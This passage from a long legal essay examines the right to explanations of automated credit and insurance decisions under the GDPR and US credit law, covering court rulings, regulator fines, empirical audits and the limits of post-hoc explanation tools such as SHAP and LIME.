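| A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, and nothing else | Not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough, for the same reason |
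| "The system is too complex to explain" | No excuse |
| A description from which the person can understand which of her data the company used | Required |
| A statement of how far different data would have changed the result | A national court could find this transparent and intelligible enough for profiling |

The last row describes the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. The Court did not require them or hold that they would always be enough.

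The Court relied on the regulators' 2018 guidelines for the points that companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision and that they need not always disclose the full algorithm. Both points are now part of a judgment that binds national courts. The Court did not use the passage in which the regulators had said that Article 15 called for general information "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". A company that had relied on that passage since 2018 was in breach even though it had followed the regulators' guidance.

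"Actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the test. It requires a faithful explanation, one that describes what produced the result rather than just a plausible story. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was simple enough, but it came with a good score, and CK had received a refusal. If the Vienna court confirmed this discrepancy, the company would have to give her access to the real profile and explain how it had arrived at a different result.

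It is less clear whether CK could verify such an explanation. The Court said she could check her own data under the general right of access. It did not adopt the expert's list and did not give her a right to the formula or to other people's scores. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" partly because it excludes the in-depth technical information needed to assess a system independently.

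### One answer that fails and one that passes

Suppose a credit agency scores people for a phone company using three inputs. Everyone starts with 40 points. The agency adds 2 points for each year at the current address, adds 3 for each year since the person opened her first bank account, and subtracts 20 for each unpaid bill on record. The phone company accepts anyone with at least 60 points.

An applicant has lived at her address for one year and had a bank account for eight, and the agency has one unpaid bill on file. Her score is 40 + 2 + 24 − 20 = 46, and the phone company turns her down. She asks why, and the agency writes:

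> We calculate scores from address data, banking history and payment history, using a recognised statistical method. We weight all data by relevance. Your score was 46. A score is only a probability, and our business customers make their own decisions.

Every sentence may be true, but the letter fails. She cannot tell whether the agency holds anything against her or whether she simply moved house too recently, so she has nothing to contest. The agency could instead write:

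> Your score was 46, and the phone company asked for 60. An electricity bill from March 2024, which our records show as unpaid, lowered your score the most. You have lived at your address for only one year, which added little. Your eight years with a bank account raised your score considerably. Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 66. If you have paid it, we will recalculate your score when we receive the receipt.

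This letter should pass because it identifies the data, shows how they affected the result and states what would have changed it. The agency has not disclosed its formula, and the applicant can look for the receipt.

A third letter might say only that she would have qualified if she had lived at her address for eight years. That is also true, since 40 + 16 + 24 − 20 = 60, and it is the kind of counterfactual the Court mentioned, but it leaves out the unpaid bill. A court that read the Court's remark about counterfactuals in isolation might accept the letter, although the applicant still could not tell which of her data the agency had used.

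With only three inputs in the score, she could learn a good deal even from the bare formula and a key to its symbols. A real score may combine hundreds of inputs in ways only a statistician could follow, so the Court did not accept a formula as an explanation.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people a right of access when access would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR's preamble protects trade secrets but adds that this should not be a reason to withhold all information. The Court concluded that each case requires weighing the right of access against the protection of trade secrets.

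A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides whether she may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

The Court rejected the Austrian exception because it fixed the outcome in advance, which a member state may not do where EU law requires a case-by-case balance. In Kaplow's terms, the Austrian legislature had written something close to a rule, and the Court replaced it with a standard. The standard is fairer to people like CK, but someone now has to pay for a decision in every dispute, and Metikoš describes the balancing procedure as burdensome. The Vienna court had also asked what rights a person should have in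 proceedings where only the judge can see the evidence, but the Court did not specify any.

Companies have an incentive to avoid the procedure. In a client briefing, the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) called it "concerning" that companies might have to show trade secrets to an authority or a court, and suggested that they reduce the risk by preparing a simple explanation that makes technical disclosure unnecessary. The law requires a simple explanation, but if the applicant is satisfied with it, no authority will compare it with the algorithm.

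### How national courts have applied the test

The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, adds that the interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue. National courts still had to decide whether a given answer was good enough, whether a secret outweighed the right to see it, and whether a lender had drawn strongly on a score.

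Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association of financial service providers about the right to information on credit scoring. In August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ordered the credit agency KSV1870 to explain the procedures it had actually applied.

The most detailed application came in OQ's case, which returned to Wiesbaden. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the 137-page judgment of late 2025. OQ had asked TeamBank for a loan of €5,000 in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 percent, which meant "significantly increased to high risk" on the scale it had developed for TeamBank's loans. SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

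The court found that SCHUFA's general description of its methods was not enough and told it to explain OQ's own score. SCHUFA had to:

- identify the data it had actually used, and say whether they included information about her neighbourhood;
- explain why those data help to predict whether someone will repay;
- rank the factors, starting with the one that had influenced her score the most;
- explain how changes in her data would have altered the score;
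- explain why 85.96 percent counted as high risk.

SCHUFA could still withhold its formula and her comparison groups, both of which the German Federal Court of Justice had protected in 2014. The ranking is new, and it is concrete enough for a regulator to notice if it is missing.

The secrecy argument was weaker than usual. In April 2025 SCHUFA had announced a new score with twelve published criteria, in place of a system with more than 250 possible factors, so that people could calculate their own results. The judges saw no plausible reason to protect the old method so strictly when the company was about to publish its successor. A company without such plans might have a stronger argument for secrecy. The judges let the Hessian commissioner choose how to make SCHUFA comply, and they allowed an appeal.

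Courts have disagreed more about who can demand an explanation than about what it should contain. An applicant seldom knows how much a lender relied on her score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a Bavarian regional court, therefore presumed that if a business pays for an agency's scores, they significantly influenced its decision unless someone shows otherwise. But a few months later, Munich's higher regional court, OLG München, held in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) that a person who invokes Article 22 to stop an agency from scoring her must set out and prove the facts of her own case. That claim was for an injunction, not an explanation, but both kinds of claim depend on whether Article 22 applies.

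Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has been similarly strict about when an explanation is owed. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's score at a credit agency, and two years later he asked the agency for information about it. The lower court found that a bad score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and thought this was enough to require an explanation. The agency appealed, asking whether it owed one because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The Supreme Administrative Court held on 11 June that it did not (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). There must have been an actual automated decision that significantly affected the man, and the lower court had never established that there was one.

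This reading fits the purpose the Court of Justice had identified, since there is nothing to contest until someone has made a decision. It also means that a person who wants to understand her score before applying for a mortgage has no right to an explanation under this article. If a company turned her down in the past, she may have to find out how it used the score before she can learn how the agency calculated it.

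In a separate ruling on the same day, the court held that the general economic statistics used in a score are not personal data, so people cannot obtain them through the ordinary right of access. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court did not decide whether an agency might have to disclose the statistics as part of the "logic involved".

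### Almost nine years to an answer

The Court of Justice gave its interpretation eight years and ten months after the EU adopted the GDPR.

| Date | Event | Years after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR | 0 |
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply | 2.1 |
| October 2019 | An Austrian court finds that Dun & Bradstreet owes CK an explanation | 3.5 |
| March 2022 | CK's case reaches the Court of Justice | 5.9 |
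| April 2023 | The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules on Uber and Ola | 6.9 |
| December 2023 | The Court of Justice decides SCHUFA | 7.6 |
| February 2025 | The Court of Justice decides Dun & Bradstreet Austria | 8.8 |
| Late 2025 | The Wiesbaden court tells SCHUFA what to explain to OQ | 9.6 |
| June 2026 | Austria's Supreme Administrative Court requires an actual decision | 10.1 |

The GDPR deliberately gave companies two years to prepare before it applied. More than two years passed between the final ruling in CK's favour and the referral of questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The case then spent almost three years there, including fourteen months on hold because of the SCHUFA case.

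## What the right to an explanation delivered in practice

Customers were asking for explanations long before the courts had decided what an explanation must contain. In December 2018, seven months after the GDPR began to apply, Swedish volunteers started writing to their home insurers. Each cited Article 15(1)(h), asked how the company had set the premium, and offered to accept a mathematical formula or a description in words.

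Dexe and colleagues organised the letters, which covered seven companies with 90 to 95 percent of the Swedish market. Three of the seven disclosed nothing about the basic workings of the insurance, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the regulation. Between December 2020 and May 2021, volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland sent the same request to another 19 insurers. Only one customer wrote to each company, so that staff would treat the letter as an ordinary request.

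### What people received

Of the 26 insurers, 21 named at least one type of data that affected the price, most often the address. Three replied without naming any, and two never replied. Only four explained how any of the data affected the price. A Danish company, for example, wrote that it charged less in neighbourhoods with few burglaries. At most four of the 26 (15 percent) therefore gave a useful answer, meaning one that tells a customer something about why she pays the price she does. No insurer gave a counterfactual explanation.

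Some companies denied that they had made an automated decision. One Finnish insurer wrote that a price is "not a decision, but an offer". Another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish company said its software merely supported a decision. These statements may all be true. In any case, a home insurance premium may not affect anyone "significantly" enough for Article 22 to apply, so it is hard to call the vague replies unlawful. The only clear breaches were the two missing replies and one that came far too late, from one of the four companies that had explained something.

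In spring 2021, researchers watched 12 German policyholders try to get the same information from 11 household insurers, including nine of the ten largest. One insurer listed the data it had used, with percentages for some of the factors. Another sent a consent form for advertising. A third didn't answer, and when the customer phoned two months later, he or she learned that no employee read the data protection mailbox. Of two people who wrote to the same insurer, one got a list of factors, and the other was told that the company multiplies a risk charge for the area by the size of the home and then deducts discounts. The company evidently had a decent explanation, but whether a customer received it seems to have depended on which employee handled the request.

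These are small samples, and the researchers recruited many of the volunteers through people they knew. But regulators had a similar impression. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed experts from privacy organisations. Most respondents thought companies should provide most of the types of information on the researchers' list, but in practice companies rarely or never provided most of them, and they often cited trade secrets to block or restrict a request.

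More recent figures concern the general right of access to one's data, which is easier to satisfy than a request for reasons. In its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb reviewed 121 requests connected with its own cases since 2018 and counted 16.5 percent as properly answered, 53.7 percent as incompletely answered and almost 30 percent as ignored. Because noyb takes companies to court, it will tend to collect bad replies, so the average customer may do better. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared replies from major online services in 2018 and 2023. It found that some were much easier to understand than others, and that the information was too vague to match with the companies' own privacy policies.

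### Two fines for unexplained refusals

The insurers' customers wanted to understand a price. People denied a credit card by a bank have more reason to persist, and in Germany some of them complained to the authorities.

Berlin's data protection authority, the BlnBDI (2024), reported that it had fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 over an automated decision. The city's report, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, explains that the bank had refused to give a customer comprehensible information about why its system had rejected a credit card application. The bank was Deutsche Kreditbank, and the customer had a good credit history and a high income, according to the entry *Deutsche Kreditbank* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties.

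Two years later, the Hamburg authority imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a financial company whose algorithm had rejected several card applicants with good credit (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). When the applicants asked why, the company's answers were too general for them to understand the decisions. According to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the company should have explained the system's criteria when it collected the data, and told any applicant who asked which factors had been decisive in her case.

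The company and the authority then agreed on new wording for the refusals, meant to let applicants understand the decision without exposing legitimate secrets. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated, and the company accepted it. So the most specific version of the duty in Hamburg is wording that one regulator negotiated with one lender. The annual report describes the wording but doesn't print it, and no court has had to decide whether it satisfies the duty.

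Both fines were far below the GDPR's maximum but still larger than the cost of writing a proper letter, at least for a lender that knows which factors were decisive.

### What legal experts thought of machine-made reasons

A lender that uses a large statistical model may not know why the model made a particular decision. Its staff can run a second program that examines the decision afterwards and produces reasons for it. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed such reasons to legal experts.

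They invented a bank that lends if a model puts an applicant's risk score below 0.5. They trained the model, a random forest that combines the results of many decision trees, on credit data from southern Germany. The experts saw the output of three tools. SHAP assigns each item of the applicant's data a positive or negative contribution to the score. DiCE gives several different counterfactuals. LORE gives a rule that accounts for the decision and another that would have led to the opposite decision.

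Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's in-house legal adviser, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, even though they were professionals, unlike the bank's customers. They had mixed opinions on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any one method complied. The experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help the customer use her rights.

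Nine participants are too few to represent a profession. State and colleagues call the work exploratory and note that studies of this type usually have small samples of people chosen for their knowledge. They also assumed that the bank was not trying to manipulate its explanations, though a bank that wanted to would have plenty of opportunity.

### One refusal, several sets of reasons

SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, are among the most common ways to explain a model after the fact. Each feeds the model altered data and measures how the score changes, so neither needs access to the model's internals.

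SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. In its simplest form, it starts with a comparison applicant, replaces that person's data with the real applicant's one item at a time, and records how much each replacement moves the score. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. LIME creates many altered copies of the real applicant's data and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the model's scores for those copies.

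Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 100 points and lends to anyone who ends with at least 60. It deducts 40 points if the applicant has an unpaid bill on record, has moved house in the past year, or both. It deducts 10 points if her income is below €25,000. An applicant with an unpaid bill, a recent move and a low income scores 50, so the lender refuses her.

SHAP can compare her with someone who has none of these problems. Whichever it adds first, the bill or the move, lowers her score by 40 points, and the other then has no effect. Averaged over both orders, each lowers it by 20 points. Income lowers it by 10 in any order.

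For LIME, take all eight combinations of the three items, and let each difference from the real applicant cut a copy's weight to a quarter. Most of the weight is then on copies that still have the bill or the move, and removing just one of the two doesn't help. The formula that fits best charges 8 points for the bill, 8 for the move and 10 for the income. Both tools have settings, and these change the answer too:

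| Method and setting | Unpaid bill | Recent move | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with someone who has none of the three | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| SHAP, compared with someone who has also just moved | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| LIME, each difference cuts the weight to a quarter | −8 | −8 | −10 |
| LIME, each difference cuts the weight to a half | −13.3 | −13.3 | −10 |

Every row in this table is arithmetically correct. The rows differ because there is no single answer to how much the bill mattered when two items can each lower her score by the same amount. If a court ordered the lender to rank the factors by influence, as the Wiesbaden court ordered SCHUFA to do, the lender could honestly put income first or last. A counterfactual would point to income, because a higher income is the only single change that would have brought her to 60 points.

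Real models have far more inputs that interact in this way. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared popular explanation methods on the same predictions and found that they often disagreed, including about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way to choose between the results and relied on rules of thumb.

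*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on the conflict of interest between a company and the person who receives its explanation. A data scientist improving a model can run several explanation methods and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but an applicant receives one letter, from a company that may prefer her not to argue. The company chooses the method and its settings, and there is usually no uniquely correct explanation to compare the result with, so the company can pick the reasons that suit it without falsifying anything. The paper concludes that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims, and that other mechanisms could often achieve those aims better.

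Suppose the unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender uses the second row of the table and writes that, compared with other people who had recently moved, the applicant lost 10 points for her income and none for her payment record, and that she would have qualified with an income of €25,000. The letter is short and intelligible, and it describes a system the lender used. It identifies her data and explains what would have changed the result, so it has a fair chance of passing the Court of Justice's test. But it gives her no reason to ask about the bill. If the lender had removed the bill and disregarded her move, she would have got the loan. If she applies again in a year, she will lose 40 points for the bill alone.

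A stricter court could object that the letter doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied", because it omits the 40 points that the lender's system deducts for a bill or a move. That objection is easy to make here because the whole system fits into three sentences. With a random forest, the court would need an expert to work out what the letter had omitted.

### A mathematical limit

Better explanation software would not solve the whole problem, because a short account of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. Rao (2025) formalizes this claim in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treating a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f and that people can understand. A function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same output as the function for every input.

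Any explanation g that is simpler than the model f, meaning K(g) < K(f), must give a different output for at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. Its length would be less than K(f), which is impossible because K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest program for f.

In the lending example, the explanation "we refuse people with low incomes" is simpler than the real system but wrong about many applicants. Someone with a low income, no unpaid bills and a settled address scores 90.

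The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it has less force against the GDPR than it may seem to. It doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or whether any real person would have those data. In general, nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a given model. Most importantly, the theorem concerns explanations of the whole model. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler and still accurate if it covers only a limited region of inputs, and a rejected applicant is asking only about their own case. So the theorem is mainly a problem for the general description that a company sends to everyone. It also supports Rao's broader conclusion that no regulation can secure together unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error.

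### Enough to object

On one view, which the Court of Justice largely shares, an explanation should give people grounds for contesting a decision. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's bill needs to learn that the lender has the bill and that a bill can count against her. She doesn't need a complete account of the model, or even to know exactly how many points the bill took off her score. It doesn't matter much whether SHAP or LIME describes the model more accurately, provided the lender's letter lists every item that could have lowered her score.

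This is a good reply for models with few inputs. It is also easy to check, since an inspector can compare the items in the letter with those in the system without settling how much each one mattered. It works less well for a model with hundreds of inputs. The GDPR requires a concise answer, so somebody has to shorten the list, and the obvious way is to keep the items that a tool such as SHAP ranks highest. Whether the bill appears at all then depends on the choice of method.

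The reply is also useful only if the problem is in the applicant's file. Even a complete and accurate list of her data will not show whether the model is unfair to people like her, so Edwards and Veale wanted outsiders to examine whole systems.

### Legislatures reopen the question

The UK has already changed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The new rules have applied since February 2026 and replace Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now make important decisions by purely automated means in most cases, without needing one of the old exceptions, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must give the person information about the decision, as well as the safeguards that Article 22(3) already required.

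British legislators therefore put a duty to inform people about individual decisions into the binding text, whereas the EU had left the explanation in a recital. But they did not specify what the information must contain. They also defined a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so whether the safeguards apply now depends partly on the word "meaningful", which had proved hard to interpret in Article 15. Ministers can settle some of these questions by regulation. British courts may take account of the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment but do not have to follow it, because the UK has left the EU.

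The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would weaken one of the main arguments against automated credit decisions, which is that they are not really "necessary". The package's amendments to the AI Act have become law, but the European Parliament and the Council were still discussing the GDPR changes in April 2026.

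A second proposal would affect who can ask for an explanation. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which it considered an abuse. As noyb points out, an employer could then refuse an employee who wanted a record of her hours for a dispute over unpaid work. A rejected borrower who only wants to correct her file should still be able to request access, since the GDPR gives her the right to correct it. It is less clear whether a borrower could request access to get evidence for a discrimination claim, one of the uses that Selbst and Powles had in mind.

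## Reasons for refusing credit in United States law

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has entitled applicants in the United States to "specific reasons" when a lender refuses them credit. This right applies whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision, and applicants don't have to say why they want an explanation. The lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can include the reasons in that letter, which lawyers call an adverse action notice, or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

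Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating and added the duty to give reasons two years later. The Senate's report on the amendment predicted that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. Applicants would also learn where their credit was weak and could correct a lender's mistakes.

### From "specific reasons" to a checklist

"Specific" is not much clearer than "meaningful", but American regulators spelled out early what it required. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B, a binding rule with an official commentary and sample forms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since taken it over. The notice must give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score enough points.

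The CFPB's current commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful", presumably because an applicant who receives fifteen can't tell which ones mattered. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as "age of automobile". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently.

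The sample forms make the notice requirement even easier to meet. Form C-1 in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of 23 possible reasons, including "Bankruptcy" and "Length of employment", plus "Other". A lender that uses the form properly has met the requirement, but ticking the closest reason is not proper use if the actual reason is different. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead an applicant who has plenty of references from other sources.

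A court case involving General Motors' finance company, GMAC, showed the limits of the checklist. In September 1980, Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 in credit to buy a BMW. GMAC refused because his credit history was short and showed no sustained monthly payments as large as those on the car. Its form letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient", which closely resembled an item on the official checklist. GMAC also marked the section on outside information as inapplicable, although it had used a credit report that wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment.

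The trial court thought GMAC was protected because its phrase resembled the one on the checklist. The appeals court disagreed, and Judge Politz explained why in *Terry S. Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). A GMAC employee had admitted that the phrase could cover "many things", and Fischl couldn't use it to improve his application, correct the report or guard against discrimination. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to consider damages.

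Even a proper notice contains much less than the Court of Justice now requires under the GDPR, where a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. But an inspector can check much of an American notice in minutes by looking at the date on the letter and comparing the listed reasons with the factors in the scoring system. American law also has a separate rule for the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the bank made the decision but the agency held the information. A lender that uses a credit score must usually disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, and must still give the applicant its own reasons for refusing her.

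### Choosing the reasons from a score

A scoring system may have far more than four factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The commentary describes two methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The reference group is either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants.

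Suppose a lender scores four factors and approves anyone with at least 120 points. An applicant gets 90, and the lender reports her two largest shortfalls.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 62 | **22** |
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 | 44 | **14** |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | **15** | 18 | 8 |
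| Recent credit inquiries | 10 | 18 | **8** | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 122 | 32 | 140 | 50 |

Compared with people who just passed, her main problems are her length of residence and the number of recent credit inquiries. Compared with all applicants, her main problems are her payment history and income. The two notices share no reasons, although the applicant, the scoring system and the score are the same. The reasons differ because the people who just passed had mediocre payment records and incomes, and made up for them with a long time at one address and few inquiries.

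Each notice follows a method that the commentary approves. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method, which is a loose test when the two methods' results can differ this much.

The choice matters if she treats the notice as advice. If she raised her points for residence and inquiries to the average of those who just passed, she would gain 23 points and reach 113, and the lender would refuse her again. If she raised her points for payment history and income to the average of all applicants, she would gain 36 and reach 126, which is enough. This lender could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, but a lender with twenty factors would have to leave most of them out.

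Even a more sophisticated method leaves choices to the lender. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a way to select reasons when the credit model combines many decision trees. The lender compares the rejected applicant with an approved one, applying SHAP's method to groups of related items instead of single items. With six groups, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model and gives an exact answer. But the lender must choose which approved applicants to use for the comparison. If credit card borrowing is the main problem, the lender must also decide whether to say that the applicant's balance is too high, her limit is too low or she uses too much of her limit.

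### Two circulars on machine learning

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can see how many points an applicant received for each factor. A machine learning model may combine the factors in ways the lender can't follow, and it may use data that applicants would never expect. Lenders had used unexpected data before. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission accused the credit card company CompuCredit of limiting people's credit partly because they spent money at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

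The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify why they had refused credit. The CFPB concluded that these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from doing so. A lender could not use its "lack of understanding of its own methods" as a defence.

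In a footnote, the CFPB addressed tools that explain a model after the fact. Because these tools only approximate the model, the lender had to be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for some models. Taken literally, this turned a duty to write a letter into a limit on which models a lender could use. It also addressed the main problem with SHAP and LIME, which can give different reasons for the same refusal.

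The following year, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the old warning against ticking the closest box to the new models. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if it believed her profession predicted her income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

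### What survived the withdrawal

On 12 May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. It gave three reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. It now wanted to issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back enforcement and so had less need for guidance. It also argued that companies had no strong claim to rely on documents that were generally non-binding. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but both circulars remain on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

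The notice gave no specific objection to either circular, and most of what they required is still law. The CFPB had based its conclusions on the Act, Regulation B, the commentary and the Fischl case, and it could not withdraw any of these by publishing a notice. A lender that ticks "income insufficient" when its model penalised the applicant's profession therefore still takes a serious risk. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can enforce the Act, and applicants can sue, as Fischl did.

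The more original parts of the circulars are less secure. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but it does not explicitly require them to validate the output of an explanation tool. A lender that relies on SHAP without checking it can now argue that the output is accurate enough, and no current CFPB guidance contradicts that argument. The lender also has less reason to expect a federal investigation, because the CFPB planned to limit enforcement to what the statutes require.

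The first circular lasted just under three years and the second less than twenty months. A regulator can issue guidance quickly because it can skip the procedure for making a binding rule, and new leadership can withdraw guidance quickly for the same reason. A company that redesigned its models to comply with the 2022 footnote may have spent money on a requirement that its competitors could soon ignore. The requirement that a company's notices match the factors in its scoring system was much older and safer to follow.

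Binding rules last longer but aren't permanent either. In 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, where it had been since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The test made lenders liable for some practices that disadvantaged protected groups, even if the lenders didn't intend to discriminate. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the law firm Steptoe expects the legal risk to move to state enforcement and private lawsuits. Massachusetts had already settled with a student lender in 2025 over fair lending violations that stemmed partly from the lender's AI models.

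Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. But if federal credit law now allows them to use models that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, an accurate notice will be less useful for exposing unlawful discrimination.

### Whether the reasons are accurate and useful

Andrew Selbst, who had defended a right to explanation under the GDPR, examined the American notices with Solon Barocas and Manish Raghavan in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). They pointed out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a "principal" reason, and they found such reasons less precise than counterfactual explanations. An applicant told that the reason was "income" knows which part of her application to look at, but not how much more she would have to earn.

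A vague definition of "principal" also weakens the protection against discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that notices can deter discrimination only if they faithfully report the grounds for the decision. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and list an innocuous reason instead. The commentary forbids this, but an inspector who only compares the notice with a list of the model's inputs would not detect it.

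*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested whether the reasons would help applicants get credit later. The researchers trained models on consumer finance data, used standard explanation methods to pick the most important factors in each rejection, and checked whether changing those factors could lead to approval. The methods often picked factors that people couldn't change or that wouldn't reverse the decision if changed, which the researchers call "reasons without recourse". They proposed scoring each factor by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. If an applicant could realistically change her number of credit cards in ten ways and three of them would get her the loan, that factor would score 0.3.

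Even a correct reason that an applicant can act on may not be enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives an example from US housing rules in which an applicant's family assets and her ownership of property are each sufficient grounds for refusal. If both apply to her and she learns about only one, she will be refused again after fixing it. She needs to know both, and two reasons would fit easily on an American notice.

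These are good criticisms of the notices as advice, but a crude form that lenders send may help more people than a sophisticated explanation they don't send. An American lender must send every rejected applicant either the reasons or an offer to provide them. Few of the European insurers that received volunteers' letters gave a useful answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those insurers may not have owed a fuller answer, and the American rules don't prove that lenders comply. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* tested methods for choosing reasons, not the letters that lenders send. To find out what the notices achieve, someone would have to follow rejected applicants and record how many corrected an error or later got a loan.

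In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). ECOA already guarantees a statement of reasons, so the audits would add more than the explanations would, particularly in detecting discrimination that no single applicant can see.

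From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then find somebody else's unpaid bill in their file even if the lender did not list it among its four reasons.

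## "Reasonable" data security and the order a court would not enforce

American lenders have a federal checklist of reasons for refusing credit, but for data security most American companies have had to work from the single word "unfair". The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has used its power over unfair practices to demand reasonable protection of customers' data.

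Congress left the word "unfair" vague on purpose. According to the history in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices in 1914. It decided against this because even after writing twenty of them into the law "it would be quite possible to invent others". In 1994 Congress added a test, which doesn't mention passwords or encryption. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits of the practice don't outweigh it.

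### Settlements as case law

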